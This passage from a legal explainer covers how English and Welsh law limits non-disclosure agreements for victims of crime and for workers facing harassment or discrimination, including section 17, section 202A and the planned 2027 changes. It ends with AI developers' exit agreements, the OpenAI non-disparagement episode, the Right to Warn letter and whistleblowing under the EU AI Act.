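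"Criminal conduct" means conduct that constitutes an offence, which, according to the official notes, means an offence in England and Wales. A person can be a victim even if nobody reported the conduct or a court acquitted the accused. The definition is not limited to particular offences, so it can include criminal breaches of safety law. It excludes conduct that is reckless or unethical but not criminal, and conduct abroad that is a crime only under another country's law. Britain's whistleblowing law, by contrast, covers wrongdoing anywhere.

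Section 17 also protects a person who "reasonably believes they are a victim", so an employee does not have to be right about whether a manager's lie legally amounted to fraud. The person must also reasonably believe that the crime harmed them. The lift engineer who knows that a brake slips in cold weather could not reasonably call herself a victim if the brake had never harmed her, even if selling the lift was an offence. A passenger injured by the brake could reasonably claim to be one. Unlike whistleblowing law, section 17 does not cover a danger that has yet to harm anyone.

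### Whom a victim may tell

The section, headed *Disclosures by victims that cannot be precluded by agreement*, covers a disclosure only if it is made to a listed recipient for the purpose specified for that recipient.

| Recipient | Purpose of telling them |
|---|---|
| Police and others who investigate or prosecute offences or carry out sentences | To let them do that work in relation to the crime |
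| Qualified lawyer | To seek legal advice about it |
| Member of a regulated profession, such as a paramedic, social worker or school teacher | To obtain professional support |
| Victim support service | To obtain support from that service |
| Regulator of a profession | To co-operate with the regulator |
| The victim's child, parent or partner | To obtain support |
| Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, since 12 December 2025 | To claim compensation |
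| Court or tribunal, since 12 December 2025 | To challenge the Authority's decision on that claim |

The victim may also speak to someone, such as a law firm's receptionist or a police interpreter, who is authorised to receive the information on behalf of one of the professional or official recipients.

The bodies in the first row include the police and, according to the government's guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms) and the Serious Fraud Office. A worker injured by an illegally unguarded machine could therefore report it directly to the Health and Safety Executive.

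The entry for regulators is narrower. It covers bodies that regulate professions, such as the General Medical Council for doctors. According to the guidance, a victim may answer the regulator's questions but may not approach it first, because the police would normally pass on the report. The word "co-operating" supports that reading but does not clearly require it. A victim who approached the regulator first could also rely on the common-law protection for reports to regulatory bodies, which the same guidance describes, or on whistleblowing law if her report met its tests.

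The list of people a victim may tell excludes friends and most relatives. It includes a partner, who can be a spouse, a civil partner or someone in an intimate relationship "of significant duration", but not brothers, sisters or grandparents. The guidance warns that a victim who confides in these relatives may be in breach of contract. Lawyers must hold a current authorisation, so a retired solicitor does not qualify. The December 2025 changes added foreign lawyers who have registered with the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales.

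Those changes also protected disclosures to the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, which section 17's original list had left out. The Authority pays people who have suffered physical or mental injuries from violent crime in Great Britain or terrorism abroad, and applicants have to describe the crime.

The protection does not cover telling a listed recipient if the victim's "primary purpose" is to release the information into the public domain. The guidance gives the example of telling a lawyer so that the lawyer can act as a spokesperson. The word "primary" allows for mixed motives. A woman who reports an assault to the police may know that a trial would make the news, but her main purpose is still to have the crime investigated.

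The list also leaves out the people who may most need a warning, such as colleagues who still work with the offender or a company about to hire him. Unlike Prince Edward Island's Act, it makes no exception for a victim's own prospective employers.

As in section 43J, a clause is void only in so far as it "purports to preclude" one of these disclosures. Parliament gave ministers a power to extend section 17 to terms that impose "an obligation or liability in connection with a permitted disclosure", such as a duty to repay settlement money after talking to the police. The drafters seem to have been unsure whether voiding a ban would also remove every financial consequence of ignoring it. Ministers did not use the power in their December 2025 changes.

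### Agreements of every kind, but only recent ones

Section 43J applies to agreements between a worker and her employer, whereas section 17 applies to "a provision in an agreement" and does not restrict who the parties can be. Section 17 therefore covers a recruit's employment contract, a settlement, a share plan run by a foreign parent company and a private deal between victim and offender. It can also help people who have never been employees, such as a hotel guest who signs an NDA after an assault.

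Section 17 is part of the law of England and Wales only. The government's guidance is for businesses there and those that use NDAs governed by that law. The section would not ordinarily cover an Edinburgh employer whose contracts use Scots law. It has no rule for an employer that chooses a foreign law for its contract with a worker in Manchester, so a court would have to decide whether the section still applied. New Brunswick's lawyers wanted to close this kind of gap.

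According to the guidance, only agreements signed on or after 1 October 2025 are affected. The date is 12 December 2025 for disclosures to the compensation authority, and for disclosures to a court or tribunal about the authority's decisions. Westminster Brief's *Draft Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Permitted Disclosures) Regulations 2025* (2025) records the minister telling MPs that the December changes would apply only to NDAs made on or after their start date.

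This cut-off comes from a general presumption in English law that Parliament does not alter the effect of existing contracts unless it clearly says so, not from the wording of section 17. The presumption protects an employer that paid for silence in 2019, relying on the law at the time, but it is much harder on the person who signed. She can report the crime to the police under the common law, but her NDA may still stop her from telling her mother. Prince Edward Island, by contrast, applied its own list of permitted disclosures to older NDAs.

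The two dates also mean that a victim of a violent assault who signed an NDA on 1 December 2025 cannot use section 17 to protect her compensation claim, but could have if she had signed it on 15 December.

### Why ministers replaced it within months

The government's October press release, *Victims freed from silence under NDA reform* (2025), called section 17 "a temporary measure". The Ministry of Justice's *Victim and Courts Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) also present it as a way to give victims some protection until a broader rule was ready.

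The main reason for a broader rule was to avoid a mismatch with employment law. Ministers were already changing that law, through what became section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, so that workers could tell anyone about harassment or discrimination at work. If section 17 had stayed as it was, a worker could have told a newspaper that her manager had harassed her, but if he had defrauded her, she could have told only the people listed in section 17.

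People who were not workers would also have been worse off. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a staff member and a guest who are both sexually assaulted on the set of a television show. The employment rule would free only the staff member to speak, while the new rule on crime would cover both.

Ministers could have lengthened the list of recipients by regulation, as they did that December. But regulations under section 17 could cover only disclosures relating to the criminal conduct itself, so they might not have protected a victim who wanted to describe how her employer handled her complaint. Ministers also wanted a new power to let some NDAs stand, which required an Act. Because of the quick change, employers that followed the guidance and wrote the list of recipients into their templates will have to rewrite those templates.

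### The replacement in the Victims and Courts Act 2026

The new Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). It replaces the whole of section 17. Wiggin's *NDAs* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the central provision, which voids a term to the extent that it purports to stop a victim from alleging or disclosing "relevant criminal conduct". This is conduct that makes her a victim, or that she reasonably believes makes her one. The provision also protects what she says about how another party to the agreement responded to the crime or the allegation.

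| | Section 17 since October 2025 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | A victim, or someone who reasonably believes they are one | The same |
| To whom | Listed recipients | Anyone |
| For what purpose | The purpose listed for that recipient | Any purpose |
| Mainly to publicise | Not protected | Protected |
| About what | Information relating to the crime | Allegations and information about the crime and the other party's response |
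| NDAs that escape the rule | None, but the rule protects only listed disclosures | Excepted agreements, on conditions that ministers set |

Under the old wording, an employer could argue that "my manager is a thief" was an accusation rather than a "disclosure of information". The word "allegation" in the new wording removes that argument, so the victim can make the accusation without attaching the evidence. She could still face a defamation claim, because the section affects only agreements.

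An employer might respond to a complaint by ignoring it, moving the victim to another office or offering her money to keep quiet. The protection covers only a response by "any other party to the agreement". If she signs an agreement with the offender alone, and it forbids her to discuss the company's investigation, the company's response is not covered because the company is not a party. She would have to argue that the details of the investigation were themselves information relating to the crime.

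A court could decide either way on whether she may reveal how much she received. A payment made because of her allegation looks like part of the employer's response to it. However, the Ministry of Justice's notes, which are not part of the law, list keeping settlement figures secret among the legitimate uses of NDAs.

Ministers promised that the new rule would free "victims and direct witnesses" to speak, and the Ministry of Justice's notes use the same phrase. However, the provision that Wiggin quotes mentions only victims and people who reasonably believe they are victims. Section 1 counts direct witnesses as victims only if they suffered harm from what they saw or heard. A colleague who watched a manager falsify safety records, but suffered no distress or financial loss, is therefore not a victim under the Act. She can still report the crime to the police under the common law, and whistleblowing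 law may protect a wider range of reports. The harm requirement would also apply to someone who saw a crime at an AI developer.

Unlike a whistleblower, a victim does not have to show that speaking is in the public interest. The law firm BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) makes this comparison and advises employers to assume that both an allegation and their handling of it could become public.

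The new section also binds the government as an employer, with some exceptions. The March 2026 text of UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* exempts agreements made for the three intelligence agencies, agreements with members of the special forces about their work, and the King's private agreements. Official secrets law continues to apply.

That text drops the power to extend the rule to terms that impose an "obligation or liability". A victim who had to return her settlement money after speaking could still argue that the repayment term effectively banned her from speaking. If the agreement instead made a bonus or shares conditional on silence, the employer could again argue from Popplewell's reasoning in the BlueBay case.

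### Agreements that could still require silence

Ministers may set conditions by regulation for an "excepted agreement", an NDA that stays binding even though it covers a crime. They may also specify to whom, for what purposes or in what circumstances a victim can still speak after signing one. The government explained in an October 2025 press release that in some cases both parties "may genuinely wish for confidentiality" about certain details.

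Ireland put its main safeguards in the statute, but the English and Welsh Act leaves ministers to set the conditions for excepted agreements. Strict conditions would keep these agreements rare, while loose ones could let employers use them to secure much of the silence that the Act otherwise prevents. If ministers brought the new rule into force without setting any conditions, no agreement could qualify.

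BDBF suggested that ministers might borrow from the conditions for workplace harassment that they consulted on between April and July 2026. It also pointed out that rules designed for employers may not suit the many other settings where victims of crime sign NDAs. For example, an employer can reasonably pay for a worker's legal advice, but it is less obvious who should pay when two neighbours settle a dispute over an assault.

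The bill's March text preserves other laws that make a term void, so even a victim bound by an excepted agreement could still go to the police under the common law or make a protected disclosure under whistleblowing law.

### Which rule applies in December 2026

The original section 17, with its December 2025 additions, still applies. BDBF concluded from the final text of the new Act that its NDA provisions need regulations to bring them into force. Some other parts of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after royal assent, but the NDA provisions did not. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 24 November 2026) promised the change "from January" but did not name a day or describe any excepted agreements.

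It is also still unclear whether the new rule will cover victims who have already signed agreements. The announcement did not address this, and the March text of the bill allowed ministers to make transitional rules when they brought each provision into force. Under the usual presumption, the new rule would apply only to agreements made after it starts.

People who signed between October 2025 and the start of the new rule have a further reason to read those regulations, because the Act replaces the section they now rely on. They should keep their existing protection, because their clauses were already void for the listed disclosures when they signed, and repealing a law does not normally revive something it has made void. An express statement in the regulations would save them from having to argue this.

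### An employee defrauded by her manager

Suppose Megan works for a furniture retailer in Swansea. Her manager, Craig, persuades her to put £8,000 into a fake staff investment scheme and keeps the money. When she complains, the company repays her and offers another £5,000 under a settlement agreement. The agreement forbids her to discuss the scheme, Craig or the company's investigation with anyone. Craig resigns and applies for a job at another retailer.

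Megan is a victim because she lost money as a direct result of fraud, even though nobody has charged Craig. The company might argue that its repayment cancelled her loss, but the test is whether she "has suffered" harm, and her distress at losing her savings would also count.

If she signs in November 2025, section 17 lets her report Craig to the police, take legal advice, see her doctor about the stress, get help from a victim support charity and confide in her husband. It does not let her tell her sister, warn her colleagues, contact the other retailer or give an interview. The compensation authority could not help her, because its schemes do not cover fraud.

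Whistleblowing law might give her more freedom. It covers fraud, and if she reasonably believed that Craig had cheated other staff too, she would have a good case that a report was in the public interest. She could then report him to a suitable prescribed person. She might even be able to go to a newspaper, since she has already told her employer, though a tribunal might ask why she had not tried the police first.

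Now suppose she signs the same agreement in February 2027. If the new rule is in force as planned and the agreement is not an excepted one, she can tell her sister, her colleagues, the other retailer and the newspaper about the fraud. She can also say that the company asked her to keep quiet. She does not need to show that speaking out is in the public interest or to have reported Craig first. The company can still hold her to a promise not to reveal its supplier prices or customer lists, and Craig can sue her for defamation if she accuses him of something he did not do.

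Signing later would not help Dev, a colleague in the accounts department who lost nothing and discovered the fake paperwork after Craig had left. Dev is not a victim, so if he has signed an NDA, he has to rely on whistleblowing law or the common law. If Megan signed in November 2025, section 17 will still not free her to warn Craig's next employer unless the regulations extend the new rule to older agreements.

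## Great Britain from 2025: clauses that hide harassment and discrimination

Much harassment and discrimination at work breaks equality law without being a crime, so the rules for victims of crime do not help the people who suffer it. Section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996 will void clauses that hide harassment or discrimination. Parliament passed it in December 2025, as section 24 of the Employment Rights Act 2025, and ministers plan to bring it into force in January 2027.

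Two House of Commons inquiries helped make the case for section 202A. The UK Government cites the Treasury Committee's work on sexism in the City of London and the Women and Equalities Committee's 2024 report on misogyny in music, both of which pointed to suppressed allegations. The music report also stressed that many people in that industry are freelancers, most of whom section 202A does not yet cover.

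Campaigners had been pressing for change since the late 2010s. The best known is Zelda Perkins, who broke her NDA to help expose the film producer Harvey Weinstein and later founded Can't Buy My Silence UK. MPs from several parties worked with her.

Nobody knows how many workers have signed such clauses. The UK government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a factsheet on the new Act, cites a survey of 4,000 adults in which 45% felt they had experienced workplace discrimination. That suggests many people have something to complain about, but it doesn't show how many of them have been silenced by an employer.

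### The university ban, and students who obeyed orders that did not bind them

Higher education providers in England are already under a stricter rule. Since 1 August 2025, they may not enter into an NDA with staff, students, members or visiting speakers about a complaint of sexual misconduct, harassment or bullying. The government's summaries of the ban mention no exception for a complainant who wants secrecy. *Restrictions on use of NDAs continue to tighten* (Downing, 2025) describes two overlapping sets of NDA rules that universities had to follow from that summer. Section 202A will add a third for their staff.

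In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, the MP Layla Moran (2026) recalls that she became involved nearly a decade ago, when a young woman came to see her on behalf of a group who were too frightened to come themselves. Each had been sexually assaulted at her Oxford college and asked to sign a gagging order when she reported it. Moran says the orders were not legally binding, but the women believed they could not talk to friends, family, doctors or therapists, let alone the press.

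This is one MP's account of what a representative told her, and Moran does not explain why the orders had no legal force. But it shows why voiding a clause may not be enough. A law voiding the orders would have changed nothing for these women, because the orders already did not bind them. A ban on using such documents might have helped, because the college would have broken the law by giving them one.

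### What section 202A voids

Section 202A applies to any agreement between an employer and its worker, "whether a worker's contract or not", including employment contracts and settlement agreements. A term is void in so far as it purports to stop the worker from alleging or disclosing information about "relevant" harassment or discrimination. The worker may tell anyone, including a journalist, and doesn't have to show that speaking is in the public interest.

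The section also protects what she says about her employer's response to the harassment or to a complaint about it. She could describe an investigation in which nobody was interviewed, or the offer of money that followed.

The same rule applies to non-disparagement clauses. A promise never to criticise the company would be void for statements about harassment, but it would still stop an employee from criticising the company's products. Terms protecting trade secrets would remain valid. British employers should avoid the Irish dispute about how much of a settlement is void, because the British rule voids a term only "in so far as" it prevents someone from speaking about such matters.

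"Harassment" and "discrimination" have the meanings given in the Equality Act 2010. Harassment has to be sexual or related to a protected characteristic, such as race, disability or age, so the section doesn't cover a manager who screams at everybody. Prince Edward Island's Act and the English university ban both cover bullying of that kind. The definition also omits victimisation, the Equality Act's name for punishing someone who complains, but the words about the employer's response should cover most of it, including a demotion in response to a complaint.

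Whether the section covers an agreement depends partly on who signed it. It does not cover a share plan run only by a foreign parent company, or a private agreement between a victim and her harasser unless he is also her employer. Job applicants are not covered because they are not yet workers, although Irish law protects them. Police officers count as employees for this purpose, but the section does not apply to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

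Section 202A uses the same verb as section 43J, "preclude", so it is equally unclear whether it covers terms that make shares lapse if the holder speaks. It also does not create a claim for a worker whose employer punishes her for speaking. She would have to rely on equality law's ban on victimisation, or on whistleblowing law if her disclosure met its tests.

### Which incidents are "relevant"

Harassment or discrimination is relevant if the employer or one of its workers is responsible for it, or if the victim is the worker who signed the agreement or one of her fellow workers. A worker who only witnessed it can therefore speak about it too, which she may not be able to do under Ireland's section 14B.

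The UK Government gives an example of an NDA that section 202A does not void. A worker sees one client harass another, then signs an NDA about it with her employer. The section does not apply because neither the harasser nor the victim works for the employer.

Suppose a hotel employs a receptionist who has signed an NDA with it.

| Incident | Does section 202A let her speak? | Why |
|---|---|---|
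| Her manager harasses her | Yes | Both work for the hotel |
| A guest harasses her | Yes | The victim works for the hotel |
| Her manager harasses a guest | Yes | The harasser works for the hotel |
| A guest harasses another guest | No | Neither works for the hotel |
| A guest harasses a cleaner supplied by an agency | No | The cleaner is the agency's worker, not the hotel's |

When the incident is not relevant, the employer's response isn't covered either. If the hotel let the other guest come back and persuaded the injured one to keep quiet, its NDA could stop the receptionist from saying so. Whistleblowing law, which has listed sexual harassment as a kind of wrongdoing since April 2026, might still protect her, but only if she told a recipient that the law allows.

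The rule on clients and guests has mattered more since 30 October 2026. According to CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker* (2026), an employer is now liable if a customer or supplier harasses a worker and the employer failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Employers therefore have a new kind of claim to settle, and section 202A will limit how far those settlements can stop workers from speaking.

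### Older contracts stay as they are

The UK government says the section will apply only to agreements made after the section and its regulations are both in force.

A woman who signed a settlement in 2019 stays bound by it, which is harsh, though the older rules on whistleblowing and reporting crime still apply. The effect on employment contracts has had less attention. Someone hired in 2024 on terms that forbid her to disclose anything about the company will still have those terms in February 2027, while a colleague hired that month on the same template will be free to talk about harassment. Unless employers reissue their contracts, the protection will spread only as people change jobs or sign new terms.

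### When a worker could still promise silence

Like the new rule for victims of crime, section 202A lets ministers set conditions for excepted agreements. The UK Government consulted on proposed conditions from 15 April to 8 July 2026.

| Subject | Proposed condition | What the government left open |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Written advice on the NDA's effect and legal limits, from a named, insured and independent adviser | Whether an Acas conciliator could be the adviser |
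| The worker's wish | A written statement to the employer, after the advice, that she prefers to sign | Whether the employer may suggest secrecy first |
| Changing her mind | 14 days to withdraw without penalty | Whether to allow a waiver or a shorter period, and whether the whole settlement would fall |
| Paperwork | A written copy for everyone, in a format they can use | Whether to require plain language or only recommend it |
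| Timing | The incident has happened, or someone alleges that it has | No alternative suggested |
| Duration | No firm proposal | Whether to require a time limit, and whether to set a maximum, such as three years |

The timing condition would stop employers from using a recruit's contract to silence complaints about harassment or discrimination that has not happened yet. Such a clause could not be an excepted agreement, even if the recruit signed it willingly.

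Most of the other conditions resemble Ireland's, with two differences that favour employers. British employers would not have to pay for the advice. The government's reasons were that somebody would have to decide who chooses the adviser and how to contain the cost, and that many employers already contribute. A worker whose employer refuses to contribute would have to pay for the advice herself or get help from a union or an advice centre, whose authorised advisers would also qualify.

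The other difference is who can propose the NDA. In Ireland the employee must request it. CMS describes the British proposal in the same way, but the consultation paper asks whether an employer should be able to suggest confidentiality and sets out the case on each side. A ban on suggesting it would make pressure less likely. But it could also hurt workers who want privacy, because one careless mention of confidentiality by a personnel manager at the first meeting might permanently rule out a valid NDA, and some workers wouldn't know they could ask for one.

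Allowing the suggestion seems more honest than banning it, since employers can hint at what they want and a ban would be hard to police. But workers' protection would then rely heavily on the advice and the 14 days. A worker who learns that she will get the money only if she stays silent can write a sincere letter saying that she prefers to sign.

The UK Government wants workers to have the same protection however they settle, including through Acas. Ireland, by contrast, exempted NDAs reached through its official mediation service from all its conditions, which gave employers a way to avoid them. But UK workers who settle through Acas will have weaker protection if the Government accepts Acas conciliators as independent advisers. A conciliator is impartial and advises both sides, whereas a worker's own adviser can tell her that the deal is a bad one.

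### The trouble with 14 days

The cooling-off period addresses the pressure on workers to sign quickly. In 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority reviewed how law firms handle NDAs in workplace complaints and found that employers often gave workers little time to sign, typically seven days. It described a "general sense of urgency" in the negotiations.

Settlements tend to come late, however. The consultation paper cites a survey of 500 HR professionals by the law firm Birketts, in which 62% of tribunal claims settled before the final hearing and around 24% settled the day before it began. If the parties sign the day before a hearing, the tribunal may cancel it, and a worker who then withdraws from the agreement on the tenth day could wait another year or more for a new date. If the tribunal keeps the original date, both sides have to prepare for a case they think they have settled.

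Withdrawal could also leave a worker close to the deadline for bringing a claim. This became less likely on 1 October 2026, when the time limit for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six.

A waiver would solve the problem just before a hearing, but an employer could make the waiver a condition of its offer. For that reason, the government was inclined not to allow one. The paper also describes New York's model, which gives a complainant 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it. She can waive only the 21-day period.

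The government also thought that withdrawing from the NDA might mean withdrawing from the whole settlement. That would be fair to an employer that had paid for silence, but workers could then use the right to withdraw only by giving up the money.

### Whom she could tell after signing

Even a valid excepted agreement would leave some conversations open. The government's proposed list builds on the one in section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act and is longer. It includes:

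- the police and other bodies that investigate or prosecute crime
- lawyers, regulated professionals such as doctors and social workers, and tax advisers
- victim support services
- regulators, whether she approaches them or answers their questions
- Acas and other services that advise on employment rights or help to settle disputes
- certain trade union representatives
- close family, including siblings, grandparents, aunts and uncles.

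The worker could tell each of these only for a stated purpose, such as getting support or legal advice. She could still make a protected disclosure under whistleblowing law.

The list leaves out friends because the government could not find a workable definition of "friend" and feared that employers would refuse to sign if a worker could tell an unlimited number of people. The parties could still name a particular friend in the agreement. The government had not decided whether to include prospective employers. A worker may need to explain to a prospective employer why she left a job suddenly, but the new employer would have no duty to the old one to keep the information confidential. Prince Edward Island compromises by letting a worker say that she signed an NDA without describing what happened.

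### Agency workers and the self-employed

Section 202A uses the usual definition of "worker", not the broader one in whistleblowing law, which also covers agency staff and several other groups. Ministers can widen the section 202A definition by regulation.

If a guest harasses the hotel's agency cleaner, for example, section 202A voids a gagging clause in her contract with the agency but not one in an NDA she signs with the hotel. Staff on secondment have the same problem with NDAs they sign with their hosts. Extending the section to both groups would free them to speak, and would let the receptionist speak about what happened to them.

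The UK Government also asked about people on work experience, student nurses and midwives, and self-employed NHS practitioners. It was more hesitant about the self-employed in general, whose contracts may be unwritten, may last an afternoon or several months, and may be with a private householder. It suggested starting with ordinary workers and adding other groups later.

That order is easier to administer, but it leaves out people with good reason to want the protection. A freelance camera operator, for example, depends on the next booking and usually has no HR department to complain to.

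### The start moves to January 2027

In April 2026, the UK government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), a timetable for the reforms, scheduled the NDA regulations for 2027 but gave no month. Ministers later indicated September. On 24 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that people who experience or witness harassment at work would be able to speak out "from the start of next year", when the new rule for victims of crime also begins.

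The announcement followed a week of pressure. Moran had raised the subject at prime minister's questions, where Andy Burnham promised to look at freelancers. She then wrote to him that fans and other members of the public needed protection too. Perkins had told her that most of the people who signed NDAs in one recent high-profile case were freelancers or members of the public, and that the current reforms would not have covered them. The government now says that in 2027 it will set out next steps to ban harassment NDAs outside the workplace, "including for freelancers and fans". It has not published a draft or a date for changing the law.

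Perkins welcomed the promises as "hugely significant" but said they still had to become reality. The regulations on excepted agreements are the most urgent gap. CMS's tracker, updated the day after the announcement, lists the government's responses to several other consultations on the 2025 Act but none to this one, and still describes the conditions as proposals. Ministers have had the power to make the regulations since January 2026, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them, which leaves little time.

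If section 202A started without those regulations, every new NDA between an employer and a worker would be void so far as it covered relevant harassment and discrimination, even if the worker had asked for it. Some campaigners would welcome that. The announcement did not mention excepted agreements, and promised to make sure there are "no exceptions or loopholes" that keep others silent, which is hard to reconcile with a consultation about exceptions. The factsheet, however, assumed that the section and the regulations would start together.

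Employers have lost about eight months of preparation time. An employer drafting a settlement in December cannot yet know what conditions a similar settlement will have to meet a few weeks later.

### Should the law forbid lawyers to write these clauses?

Moran and Perkins want to go further and ban lawyers by law from drafting such clauses in any civil case. Moran argues that professional rules already stop lawyers from writing NDAs to hide known fraud, and that the same should apply to harassment, discrimination and bullying. She also thinks a ban would be quicker than protecting employees, students and freelancers one group at a time. It would spare victims the decision whether to sign, which they often make in the middle of a trauma, when the money could change their lives and people are telling them that a fight would affect them for the rest of their lives.

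The Oxford students' experience is the best argument for the proposal. They obeyed a document rather than a rule of law, and a ban on drafting such documents would mean fewer of them. It would also give lawyers a personal reason to refuse when a client asks for one. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's current warning notice warns solicitors in England and Wales against taking unfair advantage of the other side, for example by imposing artificial time limits or stopping someone from keeping a copy of the NDA, but it does not forbid NDAs about harassment as such.

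But a ban aimed at lawyers would miss anyone else who writes a contract, such as a college administrator copying an old template. Parliament would also struggle to define the banned clauses, because an ordinary promise to keep all company information secret covers harassment too. A penalty for blocking protected disclosures would be hard to draft for the same reason.

The proposal also conflicts with the idea of an excepted agreement. If a worker wants a binding promise of silence on both sides, someone has to draft it, and she is better off if a lawyer does. Moran would presumably answer that nobody should be able to buy silence on these subjects at all. Canadian legislators have been debating the same choice between banning such agreements and allowing them under conditions.

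### Objections about money and privacy

The consultation paper sets out several ways tighter rules could hurt workers. An employer that values silence may offer less money if the silence expires after three years, or may refuse to settle on confidential terms if the worker can tell her next employer. The government does not estimate how much payments are likely to fall.

Other changes, however, will give employers more reason to settle, with or without a promise of silence, because they will have more to lose at a tribunal. From 1 January 2027, workers can claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, and the cap on compensation for it will end. Compensation for discrimination already has no cap, so the shorter qualifying period is the bigger gain for many of the workers whom section 202A protects.

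As in Prince Edward Island, the law restricts only the worker's promise of silence, so a complainant who wants privacy can still get a binding promise of confidentiality from the company.

A victim of harassment cannot be sure that her colleagues will keep quiet, because section 202A also protects witnesses. It will void a clause that stops a fellow worker from describing what happened to her, even if she would rather nobody knew. In the *Telegraph* case, the Court of Appeal gave weight to complainants who supported the injunction, but section 202A contains no test of what the victim wants. She would have to rely on the law of confidence and privacy, which the section does not change. If the harassment was a sexual offence, it is also generally a crime in England and Wales to publish her identity without her consent. Neither protection would stop a colleague from gossiping in the office about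 harassment that was not a crime, unless she was prepared to go to court.

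## AI developers since 2024: exit agreements and the EU rule on reporting breaches

Section 202A will let an AI developer's British employees describe harassment at work. It would have been little use against the industry's best-known gagging clause, which banned all criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had included this clause in its terms for departing employees.

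### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to the passage of Piper's article that Willison reproduces, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and admitting that the agreement existed was also a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

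The ban covered opinions about public facts, as well as secrets. Whistleblower Network News quotes Piper's example of a former employee who might break the ban by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published research paper was low-quality.

One OpenAI letter gave leavers 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that threatened leavers with the loss of vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but the threat could have kept people quiet even if the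 company never carried it out.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, are probably more common in individually negotiated exits, so the exception may have left some senior people bound. At least one release letter covered only non-disparagement and a promise not to recruit former colleagues, so any duty of confidentiality remained.

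Popplewell allowed the loss of fund units in the BlueBay case partly because they had not yet vested. An English court might have treated OpenAI's threat more strictly. Its leavers had already earned their units, so a term that took them away for breaking a promise would look more like a penalty. The company could have answered that its documents had always made the units conditional on signing. Either way, British and Irish whistleblowing laws would have voided the ban on criticism only for protected disclosures, which do not include calling a paper low-quality.

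OpenAI changed its own contracts, but the law that had allowed the old terms stayed the same. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that AI companies in most jurisdictions can still use restrictive NDAs to prevent most kinds of whistleblowing. American courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee cannot be sure in advance that a court will do so.

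### The "Right to Warn" letter and the companies' promises

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies, which might be ignoring the problem. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage in support of a new American law.

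The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risk. They also wanted companies to provide an anonymous way to report these concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to protect people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets.

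The following month, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The case was unresolved when Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025. Section 23 of Ireland's 2014 Act would probably void such a consent requirement.

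OpenAI later said it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues doubted whether this amounted to a promise not to retaliate, and noted that the statement did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had also used non-disparagement clauses in some agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its safety policy of October 2024, it added that future clauses would not stop anyone from raising such concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

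OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under the code, one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

These commitments cover more speech than many statutes do, because they concern safety rather than lawbreaking. They are also easier to withdraw, because a company can rewrite a policy without asking its staff. A worker may have no claim for breach of the old policy unless it was part of her contract.

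Staff also need to know about the promises. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who had not known of any government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. The remark comes from an anonymous survey whose full results had not yet been published, so it cannot show how common the belief is. If it is common, clauses that no court would enforce are still keeping information from regulators.

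### Where the developers' staff work

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people in Dublin, where Google and Meta run large parts of their European business. In Canada, the developer Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto, and Google and Meta have had AI research teams in Montreal.

Employees in a Dublin office can learn about a safety problem even if no models are trained there. An employee who prepares documents for European regulators might see a risk assessment or an incident report before almost anyone outside the company.

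Of the three countries, only Ireland is in the EU, so its workers benefit most from the Whistleblower Directive. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive for AI workers, a person based outside the EU is also covered if she has an EU employment contract. An engineer in London with an ordinary British contract is not covered.

### Article 87 and the duties an employee can report

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for companies that supply or use AI in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Article 87, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Before then, the directive protected workers who reported concerns about AI only if the concern fell under a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

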